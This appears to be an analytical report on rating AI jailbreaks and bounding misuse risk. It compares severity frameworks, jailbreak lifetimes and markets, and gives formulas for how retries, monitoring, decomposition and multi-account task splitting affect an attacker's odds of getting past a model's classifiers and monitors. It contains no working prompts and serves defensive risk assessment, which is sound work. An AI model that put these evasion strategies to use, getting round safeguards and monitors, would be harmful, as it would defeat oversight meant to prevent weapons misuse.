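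That score would have decided the Fable 5 case. Anthropic said the Amazon jailbreak added nothing to existing tools, which would make it CJS-0. If the government was right that it gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, it would score at or near the top for capability gain. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which question to settle, but they would still have needed someone to settle it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this by reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models.

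### How CNAS would score a jailbreak

CNAS also suggests judging severity on four axes. Universality is whether a jailbreak works on one prompt, on many prompts in a domain, or across several domains. Depth is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or extended agentic work. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

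Suppose someone posts a prompt online that gets a model to answer nearly any question about breaking into computer networks, usually on the first try. The answers save an experienced hacker a little time compared with existing tools. The prompt stops working if the user asks the model to carry out an attack.

| Feature of the invented jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better help than existing tools | Capability gain: low, but above zero | Unlocks: low |
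| Answers nearly any question about hacking | Breadth: high | Universality: middle |
| Gives advice but won't carry out an attack | Ease of weaponization: unclear | Depth: lowest |
| Prompt posted online | Discoverability: full score | Diffusion: highest |

The third row is hard to score on Anthropic's scale. Using the prompt takes no skill, which suggests a high score, but the hacker still has to do most of the work of the attack, which suggests a low one. Depth is easier to judge and would have captured AISI's progress on Fable 5 from single answers to several steps of agentic work. But the CNAS scale has no axis for the skill or number of retries needed to use a jailbreak once someone has it.

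The two approaches differ more if the answers are no better than those from a free tool. Under Anthropic's draft, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 and the other scores no longer count. Under CNAS's approach, only the score for unlocks changes. CNAS gives no rule for combining the four scores, so an official could still be alarmed by an openly published jailbreak that covers a whole domain. Anthropic's rule is better for deciding whether to withdraw a model today, because wide access to useless help does no harm. But the breadth would still be worth recording, because the same technique might work on a more capable model released a few months later.

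### What has happened since July

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it aims to provide a common way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

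The Forum scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four axes, which are close to Anthropic's but have slightly different names. Capability gain again limits the overall rating. A zero on that axis means that developers can deal with the jailbreak through their ordinary policies, not that they should ignore it.

The bar for breadth is fairly low. A jailbreak gets the top score of three if it works, without being redesigned, in two unrelated categories of cyberattack, so it could get that score and still fall well short of the definitions of "universal" that Anthropic and FAR.AI use. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of attacks as it would be with no safeguards. That would be serious for a model like Mythos 5, but a weak model without safeguards might add nothing to the tools an attacker already has, which is how the Forum describes a score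 of zero.

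## How much help an attacker needs, and for how long

A jailbreak can contribute to a catastrophe only if it keeps working long enough for the attacker to get their questions answered. For biological weapons, published guesses at the number of questions range from one to thousands, and nobody has measured the actual number.

### How many questions

On the advice of specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It reasoned that a weapon project would itself take that long, and that someone working on one would gain far more from continuing advice than from one short conversation.

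Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, estimates that an attacker would need hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. They imagine a small team, without top experts, that gets stuck while trying to manufacture a weapon. The model replaces the human expert who would refuse to help them, so it has to give the equivalent of many hours of advice. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, says he isn't a biosecurity expert and doesn't know whether this assumption is right.

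In a footnote, they describe an alternative case in which one to 30 queries would be dangerous because the model occasionally gives a really good answer. It might suggest a strong overall approach or work like a much better search engine. They doubt that this would help much but admit that it might be a crux. It matters for their plan, which relies on monitors catching at least one of an attacker's many queries, because monitors would have few chances to catch someone who asks only ten questions.

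The gap between dozens and thousands may be smaller than it looks, since one question can easily take ten messages once the attacker has asked for clarification and corrected misunderstandings. But there is real disagreement about whether an attacker needs one good answer or months of advice, because people disagree about what stops someone from building a weapon.

Anthropic's virus-planning trial gives some support to the short case, because the helpful-only model noticeably improved novices' plans in at most 16 hours of work over two days. The trial didn't test whether the novices could carry out those plans.

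A little evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several scientists who used Claude for biological research with both beneficial and harmful uses. One exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Another drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that either intended harm, and working scientists are a poor guide to what novices need. But the two cases fit the idea that planning can take hours while ongoing research takes weeks.

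### Why duration changes the bar

Suppose a jailbreak works for four days before the developer patches it, and two people use it. The first wants a plan and has the skills to follow it. He gets the plan on the first evening, so the patch makes no difference to him. The second is a novice whose experiments will keep failing for two months. When something goes wrong in the third week, she can no longer use the jailbreak to get help.

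Quick patching is therefore a strong defence against a novice who needs prolonged help, but almost no defence against an attacker who needs only a plan. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It had no confident view of how likely this was, and provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, which therefore covers the case in which its defences work best. These attackers still face an obstacle, because the classifiers are also meant to block short requests.

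### One day in five to ten

Anthropic's argument that its safeguards were sufficient is mostly about publicly known universal jailbreaks, meaning ones anyone can find by searching for terms like "jailbreak". These used to be very easy to get. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024 and ranked them by users' votes.

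Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to become rare for models with its new classifiers, because they are hard to find and few people have a reason to look. Few have a reason because the classifiers block a narrow range of topics and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. Anthropic also expected to hear about new jailbreaks quickly, through its bounty programme and companies it pays to watch criminal forums, and then to fix them quickly. Its forecast of one day in every five to ten, or less, is a judgement based on these expectations, because it had no record of how long jailbreaks had lasted from which to calculate a figure.

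At that rate, an attacker with a 60-day project would have six to twelve days of access. That could be plenty if their questions can wait for a day when they have access, since somebody with 50 questions could ask them all in a day.

Questions the attacker has at the start can wait for an open day, but questions about a failed experiment arise only after it fails. If open days came at random, an attacker with a new problem would wait four to nine days on average for the next one. Ten such problems, each arising only after the last was solved, would add 40 to 90 days. This would roughly double the project's length, which might discourage some attackers but wouldn't stop a patient one. The attacker could also shorten the delay by asking in advance what is likely to go wrong.

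Open days would probably come in runs, since a jailbreak keeps working until somebody patches it. Six open days might mean full access for most of one week, then none for nearly two months. For an attacker, that is better for planning than six scattered days but worse for troubleshooting. The forecast does not distinguish between the two patterns.

The forecast also covers only Anthropic's models. If four equally capable models were each open on one day in ten, independently of each other, at least one would be open on about 34% of days, or about 21 days out of 60. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report already describes a case of switching between models, in which the operator of a platform for life scientists set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

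Anthropic expected risk to be further reduced because public jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse. Its own researchers have since published evidence against this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of the strongest model they tested by only 7.7% on average. They advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe.

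It is also hard to tell whether a working jailbreak was available on a given day. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that people bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks almost immediately. But Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined examples shared by one researcher and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. If Anthropic is right, those examples don't show that a jailbreak was available, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

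### Other ways to get lasting help

Anthropic listed six other routes and considered each of them unlikely.

An attacker who privately found a universal jailbreak could get months of use from it only if he found it well before the bounty hunters, testers and hobbyists who are also looking. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if the search takes 50 hours, so skilled people have a decent reason to report what they find. Bounties work less well against a team that is better than the bounty hunters. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it may in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current testing can simulate. One reason to worry about this is that when Zhu and colleagues tried a known automated attack on three models with Anthropic's deployed classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the filter with little loss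 of quality.

An attacker could also buy a jailbreak. Anthropic thought this unlikely to work for long, because every seller and buyer would have to hide the jailbreak from the company and forgo the bounty for reporting it, and the purchase itself could expose the attacker. But there is a market. The security company Group-IB counted 251 posts requesting or selling jailbreaks on dark web forums in the first three quarters of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Prices can be low. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* reports that criminals rented out altered versions of existing models for €60 to €100 a month.

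It is much less clear what buyers get for their money. In its June 2026 *Flash Report*, the security company ZeroFox found a Telegram seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Opus 4.8, but it found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. One forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 within a day of its release and posted the technique for others. Stevens says in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that earlier jailbreak prompts often didn't work. Buyers also have to trust the seller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes an illicit service whose operator can read every prompt its customers send, which is a risk for anyone planning a mass killing. This evidence is nearly all about cybercrime, so it shows that people trade jailbreaks but not that anyone sells one good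 enough for a biological weapon.

A third route is to abuse trusted access, either by getting approved for a model with fewer safeguards or by stealing an approved customer's key. Anthropic expected its vetting and monitoring to prevent this. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

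That gap opened in the same month that Anthropic published its forecast and lasted eleven months, though this doesn't mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. For those 50,000 people, the proportion of open days was 100%, and they didn't need a jailbreak for the classifiers. A forecast about public jailbreaks can be accurate and still miss most of the access that attackers could have had.

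Stolen keys can last a while too. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Three weeks is a substantial part of a 60-day project, although the key was apparently an ordinary one, so the classifiers would still have applied. A ban doesn't always end access for long either. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for life scientists, he was back within days.

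Two of the routes involve stealing the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. The thief could remove the safeguards and use the model himself, or distribute it. Either would be worse than a jailbreak in one respect, because Anthropic couldn't patch a stolen copy or ban its users. Anthropic thought its security would stop the vast majority of thieves, and expected to notice if a stolen model became widely available.

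The last route is to ask only questions that look harmless. Anthropic said it designed its classifiers to block this too, but they can't block everything that might help an attacker. For instance, they allowed the one-hour grant application because its stated aim was legitimate.

### How fast developers patch

Anthropic's best evidence for quick repairs is the retraining test that cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The attacks came from about 16,000 prompts that people had written while testing an earlier classifier. Anthropic split these by date and trained the new classifier only on variations of the earlier ones. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

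This is encouraging because the classifier faced attacks it hadn't seen. But both halves came from the same testing exercise, so many of the later attacks were probably similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic expects some future techniques to get around this kind of retraining completely, and says fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

Developers also can't start fixing a jailbreak until they know about it. If Anthropic takes two months to notice a jailbreak and one day to fix it, the attacker has time to finish the whole 60-day project. Fast detection therefore matters far more than fast retraining when a jailbreak is secret.

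### Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that skilled attackers have a reason to delay using their jailbreaks. Using one makes the developer more likely to discover it, and next year's model will be more useful to attack. If so, the jailbreaks that defenders see today are weaker than the best ones that exist.

The essay includes a simple model of this choice. Suppose a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every *h* months, and the capabilities of AI models double every *t* months. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *d* months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is then:

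2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*)

The first part shrinks as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work, and the second grows as models improve. The value is highest when *d* is about 1.44*h* − *t*, or when *d* is zero if that expression is negative. The essay uses a 4.3-month doubling time, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. With that figure, a jailbreak with a half-life of one year is worth saving for about 13 months, while one with a half-life under three months is worth using immediately.

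So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that unknown software flaws survive for about five years before someone finds and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, because developers keep replacing both the model and its classifiers, while flawed code can stay unchanged for years.

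The model also fits some attackers better than others. A criminal group or an intelligence agency can profit from a jailbreak many times, so it makes sense for them to wait for a better target. Someone planning a single attack mainly needs an AI model that is good enough, and once one exists, waiting only increases the risk of losing access.

Anthropic's forecast may therefore be a reasonable guide to the access a novice would get from public jailbreaks, but it probably understates the access of a well-funded team. The size of that gap is hard to estimate from records of misuse. Of the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, only one involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards could explain this, but it could also be that attackers are saving their best jailbreaks or that Anthropic hasn't caught them.

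## How bypass chances combine over many steps

An attacker who needs many answers has to get past a model's safeguards many times. A safeguard that stops half of all attempts might make a long project almost hopeless or barely slow it down, depending on whether the attacker can retry after a refusal, whether anyone is watching, and whether getting one answer makes the next easier to get. Each case has a simple formula.

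### One try at each step

Suppose a project has eight steps, and the attacker needs a different answer from the model for each. They get one try per step, and each try has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The tries are independent, meaning that success on one step doesn't change the odds on the next. Their chance of getting all eight answers is about 0.4%. With *n* steps and a chance *p* of success at each, the chance of completing them all is:

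*p*^*n*

The chance of completing every step falls quickly as projects get longer. An attacker who succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete an eight-step project in 43% of attempts, but a 40-step project in only 1.5%.

The formula fits a service that closes an account after the first blocked request. Few developers would want to do that, because their classifiers also block harmless requests, so the policy would lose them innocent customers. If people can rephrase a question and ask again, the 0.4% figure makes the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

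### Free retries

If the attacker has *k* tries at a step, they fail only if every try fails. Their chance of getting through that step is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose much better safeguards reduce the chance that each try works to 1%. With 100 tries at each step, the attacker has a 63% chance of passing any given step and about a 3% chance of passing all eight. With 500 tries at each step, or 4,000 in total, the chance of passing all eight rises to about 95%. An attacker can automate that many requests, so a 99% refusal rate gives little protection if repeated attempts carry no penalty.

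Even the 3% figure is probably too low. It assumes that the attacker gives up on a step after 100 tries, even if another step took only ten. An attacker who can divide the same 800 tries among the steps as needed has about a 55% chance of finishing.

On the other hand, the formula treats every request as equally hard, which can make retries look far more effective than they are. Suppose each try works 2% of the time for half of all requests and never works for the other half, so the average is still 1%. After 500 tries at each step, the attacker will almost certainly have answers to the easier requests and none to the others. If the eight steps are drawn at random from both halves, the attacker has about a 0.4% chance of finishing, because all eight must be easier requests. The formula gives 95%.

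Real requests probably don't divide so neatly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as varying smoothly between requests. In this model, the share of requests still unanswered after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−*α*), so it shrinks more slowly when *α* is smaller. Suppose *α* is 0.4 and 40% of requests are unanswered after 100 tries. After 1,000 tries, about 16% would still be unanswered, whereas the equal-difficulty formula predicts 0.01%.

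Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with one try per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean curve, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating much further.

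Retries also help only if the attacker can tell when one has worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests many times. The success rate appeared to be 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when another model graded the answers. A novice can likewise tell that the model didn't refuse, but may not know whether its answer is right. If they accept the first answer they get at each step, and half of such answers are wrong, their chance of getting eight correct answers is again 0.4%, however many retries they have.

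### Forecasting rare failures

Developers face the retry problem on a larger scale, because a test might include a few thousand queries while the public sends billions. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. When the chances differ between queries, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

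The values of *p* are hard to find for queries nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure how likely each test query is to get the harmful output, even if the model almost always refuses it. On a suitable scale, the risk of the worst queries rises in a roughly straight line as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

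They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tested, the share was 72%, and the average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but too rough to support a precise claim that a model is safe.

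Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to three orders of magnitude, far short of billions of queries. They also assumed that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A real attacker would learn from each refusal and adapt, so the forecasts could be much too low for a skilled attacker. The forecasts could be too high for a long project, because the formula counts a single harmful answer anywhere as a failure, while the attacker with eight steps needs eight harmful answers.

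### When detection ends the attempt

Retries stop being free if each one risks exposure. Suppose monitors catch each query with probability *d*, and catching one ends the attempt. The chance that they stop the attacker within *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

In a worked example from Greenblatt and Shlegeris's essay for Redwood Research, human reviewers can check only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to a biology model. A competent attacker disguises their queries well, so each has just a 5% chance of being checked. But if the attacker needs 100 queries, the reviewers have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. A monitor that misses 95% of harmful queries can therefore be a strong defence, because it only has to catch one.

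The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on the number of queries they need. If they need only ten, the same monitor, which flags 5% of harmful queries, would catch them 40% of the time. To catch that attacker 99.4% of the time, it would have to flag 40% of harmful queries.

Failed tries can also expose an attacker, and Redwood Research's plan has monitors look for attempted jailbreaks as well as harmful answers. The table combines the two formulas to show how much this helps against the earlier attacker with eight steps and a 1% chance per try, who now keeps trying until they finish or get caught.

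| Chance that monitors catch each try | Chance that the attacker finishes all eight steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | about 1 in 2.4 million |

Without monitoring, classifiers that block 99% of tries do not stop this attacker. But they do force the attacker to make hundreds of tries, so adding a monitor that catches just 1% of tries stops the attacker almost every time.

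These figures assume that detection ends the attempt. If a banned attacker can open a new account and keep the answers they already have, a 5% detection rate gives them about 20 queries per account, so they could ask 100 questions with about five accounts. Redwood's plan therefore includes checking a passport or similar document before anyone can use the biology model, and reporting people to the police as well as banning them.

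Detection also has to come in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups. Some of the tests used harmful tasks from an existing dataset, each made up of three to 13 harmless-looking requests, with a median of seven. If shown one harmful and one harmless conversation, the recommended monitors would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm between the AI's first harmful action and the completion of the attacker's goal.

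An alarm that comes too early would still stop an attacker, although it may have been partly luck. The formula counts a late alarm as a detection, even though it doesn't stop the attacker. Pramod and colleagues also let monitors raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations in their main comparison. Redwood's example allows them on only 0.1% of queries, so good results on this benchmark don't show that a monitor could meet Redwood's assumptions.

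The chance of detection also depends on how much of the attacker's activity the monitor can see. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, producing a phishing kit and writing instructions for a petrol bomb. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained every part of the task, 26% when the parts were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. A run counted as successful if it produced half of the items on a checklist, which is much easier than completing every step of a weapon project.

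Isak and Dressman suggest that developers keep a running record of the harmful components each user has obtained, so that users can't reset it by starting a new conversation. This would help against an attacker with one account, but they didn't test it against someone who spreads the work over several accounts.

### When one jailbreak opens every step

The formulas so far treat each step as a fresh gamble. A universal jailbreak changes this, because whoever gets past the safeguards once can expect to do so again. Suppose a share *u* of attackers have a universal jailbreak that also defeats the monitors, and everyone else has an independent chance *p* at each step. The share who complete all *n* steps is:

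*u* + (1 − *u*) × *p*^*n*

If one attacker in 50 has such a jailbreak and the others have a 50% chance per step, about 2.4% of attackers complete eight steps. With 40 steps, the figure falls only to 2%, even though an attacker without the jailbreak has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finishing. Making a task longer therefore stops almost everyone who lacks the jailbreak, but it doesn't stop those who have it, provided that the jailbreak keeps working until they finish.

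A jailbreak is much less useful to an attacker if it defeats the classifiers but not the monitors. If monitors still catch 5% of queries, someone who needs 100 queries has a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection, and the share of all attackers who succeed falls from 2% to about one in 8,500. A red team that reports a universal jailbreak without checking whether the monitors detected it has therefore left out much of what a developer needs to know.

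Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan fails if an attacker can consistently get past both the model and the monitors. It hopes this will be very hard because the developer would ban people before they could practise much. But attackers might practise elsewhere. Redwood's essay suggests a red team could build a copy of the defences from openly available models and look for attacks that also work on the real system.

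Monitor failures can also be correlated without a universal jailbreak. A 5% average detection rate could mean that monitors catch 10% of queries from half of all attackers and none from the other half, perhaps because those attackers disguise their questions in a way the monitors don't detect. Over 100 queries, the monitors would then stop about 50% of attackers instead of 99.4%. A developer who wants to use the 99.4% figure should therefore measure both the average detection rate and how much it varies between attackers.

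### What the public challenge implies

Of the 339 people who passed the first question in Anthropic's public challenge, four passed all eight. If everyone had the same independent chance at each of the seven further questions, that chance would be about 53%, because 0.53^7 is roughly four in 339. The challenge doesn't support applying the same 53% to a 40-question project, which would give someone a chance of about one in 100 billion of getting through every question.

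One problem is that people differ in skill. The results would have looked the same if four of the participants could have answered any question given enough time and the other 335 had no real chance. About 1.2% of participants would then finish a 40-question project, and the 53% figure would not apply to any participant.

Many participants may also have stopped trying. According to Sharma and colleagues, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, or roughly 11 hours each, while everyone who finished needed at least 33. A participant who lost interest on question three counts as having failed it, but someone determined to build a weapon might have carried on. The 53% therefore partly reflects how long participants were willing to keep trying.

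Sharma and colleagues judged, though, that only one of the four who finished had a universal jailbreak, meaning one that could get an answer to any question at will. Another was a borderline case, because that person had to supply parts of the last answer themselves and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two didn't qualify. Two more people passed seven questions but not the eighth.

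Anthropic also reports that the last question took at least three hours of active work, even for people who had already answered the other seven. At that rate, 40 questions would take at least 120 hours. Success on one question therefore makes the next one easier, but the next one still takes work, so the actual chance of getting through every step lies somewhere between the results of the independent and universal formulas.

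The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also didn't ban anyone or update the filter during the challenge, so participants could keep retrying. They averaged almost 900 messages each. If monitors had a 0.1% chance of catching each message and ended the attempt when they caught one, they would have had a 59% chance of stopping someone who sent 900 messages.

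### Steps that don't need a jailbreak

These formulas count only the steps where an attacker has to get past the safeguards, which may be far fewer than the project's total. If textbooks cover five of eight steps, an attacker with one try and a 50% chance at each of the other three succeeds 12.5% of the time, about 30 times as often as someone who needs the model for all eight. If the attacker can ask the model about all eight and then find any three missing answers elsewhere, the chance rises to 36%.

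This objection is strongest when attackers can also use other AI models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) simulated an attacker with a strong model that had safeguards and a weak one that had none. The weak model couldn't answer the harmful questions itself, so the attacker used decomposition, asking the strong model harmless-looking questions and having the weak one combine the answers.

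On 50 difficult biology questions, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly and 19% under the best conventional jailbreak. Decomposition, which splits each question into smaller ones, raised accuracy to 51%. GPT-5 answered only about half of the smaller questions, so an attacker could do fairly well without getting every piece from the strong model. For several other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, conventional jailbreaks worked about as well as decomposition or slightly better. Decomposition seems to help most when a model is good at refusing openly harmful requests.

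The 51% probably overstates what an attacker would gain. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers would have come from guessing, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a procedure. Brown and colleagues also treated an answer as correct if three capable models agreed on it.

The steps an attacker can learn from other sources are also likely to be the easy ones. Developers can focus their safeguards on the remaining steps, so the attacker's chance of success on those may be well below the average for the whole project. If the three steps missing from the textbooks each have a 10% chance instead of 50%, an attacker with one try at each succeeds only 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an attacker who needs the model for all eight steps at 50% each.

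## What partial, noisy or fragmentary answers are worth

The formulas for combining steps treat each answer as either obtained or blocked. Jailbreaks often produce something in between, and its value depends on what the attacker can add.

Suppose the bakery's rival gets something useful out of the chatbot, but not the full, correct recipe. If the recipe is missing the oven temperature, he has to notice the gap, but he can fill it from any cookbook. If the recipe is complete but one quantity is wrong, he has no way of knowing which one. If he asks only innocent questions about eggs and flour, he might get accurate answers, but he has to know what to ask and how to combine the answers. If he gets only a single true sentence about why the middle sinks, it helps him only if he can already do everything else.

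### Answers with details missing

Anthropic's main measure of quality is rubric grading, which mostly detects missing details. Researchers build a rubric by collecting answers from a helpful-only model and listing the specific details that recur. A jailbroken answer scores points for the details it contains. In its public challenge, Anthropic set a pass mark for each of the eight questions and reported the average score of the jailbreaks that passed.

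| Question | Pass mark | Average passing jailbreak | Average helpful-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

On seven of the eight questions, passing jailbreak answers earned 59% to 75% of the points of a helpful-only answer. Question 2 is the exception, probably because the jailbreak averages exclude failed answers. Excluding them raises the averages throughout the table, and on question 2 even the helpful-only model barely reached the pass mark.

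Anthropic warns that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed, instead of trying to improve their answers. The figures strongly support this, since the average on six of the eight questions is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The averages for those six questions therefore reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark more than how much a jailbreak can extract.

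Even if a jailbreak loses a third of the details, the loss could matter a little or a lot to an attacker, because rubrics give equal weight to details found in every textbook and details only specialists know. If the classifiers work as intended, the missing third contains a disproportionate share of the specialist details, and the answer is worth less than two thirds of a complete one.

### Answers with errors mixed in

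A rubric often misses errors, because an answer can contain most of the expected details and still get one wrong that ruins the procedure. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight chemical weapons tasks from Anthropic's earlier research. A model planted realistic mistakes in good answers, which were then graded again. The rubric score fell for only 10.5% of the mistakes. A strong model that compared each part of an answer with a reference answer caught 50.9%.

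Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers. The rubric matched their preference 75% of the time, compared with 72% for picking the longer answer and 88% for the comparison method.

Rubrics can also give low scores to correct answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues used rubrics built from models' answers to score published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals. The published procedures contained about 40% of the details on the rubrics, roughly the same as a fairly weak open model's answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%. So a score of 6.0 against 9.6 shows that a jailbroken answer differs from what an unprotected model usually writes, but it is a rough guide to whether the answer would work.

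Other common ways of grading jailbreaks have similar problems. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 deliberately wrong answers that models had given instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which looks up each step online and checks the order of the steps, still accepted 42%. It also rejected 22% to 51% of the answers counted as successes by three of the four earlier benchmarks they tested.

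Wu and colleagues did not separately confirm that each of the 154 answers was wrong. Their method also relies on web searches, so it would probably reject correct details that aren't online, which are where a model could add the most. Still, published success rates, including FAR.AI's, don't account for correctness, so they probably overstate how often a jailbreak produces something usable.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes recording superficial answers separately from wrong or unworkable ones. This would help estimate risk because an attacker can usually see that an answer is superficial and ask for more, while a novice has no such sign that an answer is wrong.

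### A trial with a working jailbreak

Grading single answers can't show whether they would help someone plan an attack. Anthropic's virus-planning trial tested this more directly by giving 24 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write their plans.

One group had internet search and another had a helpful-only model. A third group of eight participants had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer, so they had a working bypass without needing the skill to find one.

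The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had considerably degraded the model's capabilities, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same.

This is decent evidence that the jailbroken model was less useful than a model without safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it was no more useful than a search engine. With eight people in each group, a difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation of plan scores within a group was ten points, the jailbreak would have had to add about 15 points to have that chance of being detected. A benefit of five points could easily have been missed.

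The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at first, so Anthropic gave it three days while the other groups had two. The extra day makes the group's poor result more striking, although the trouble may have wasted participants' time and tried their patience. Anthropic checked that the tool could get relevant answers and helped anyone who reported errors. But the trial can't fully separate the effect of bad answers from that of an awkward tool, though an attacker with several weeks would probably get used to the tool.

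Scores for written plans are also imperfect predictors of laboratory success. A plan can score well and still fail at the first experiment, or lose points for omissions that its author would notice soon after starting work.

### Whether stronger models lose less

It is hard to measure how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy on weapons questions because few people know the right answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions, or reworded mathematics questions to trigger a model's real safeguards. Then they tried eight types of jailbreak and checked the answers.

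They define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers the model gives.

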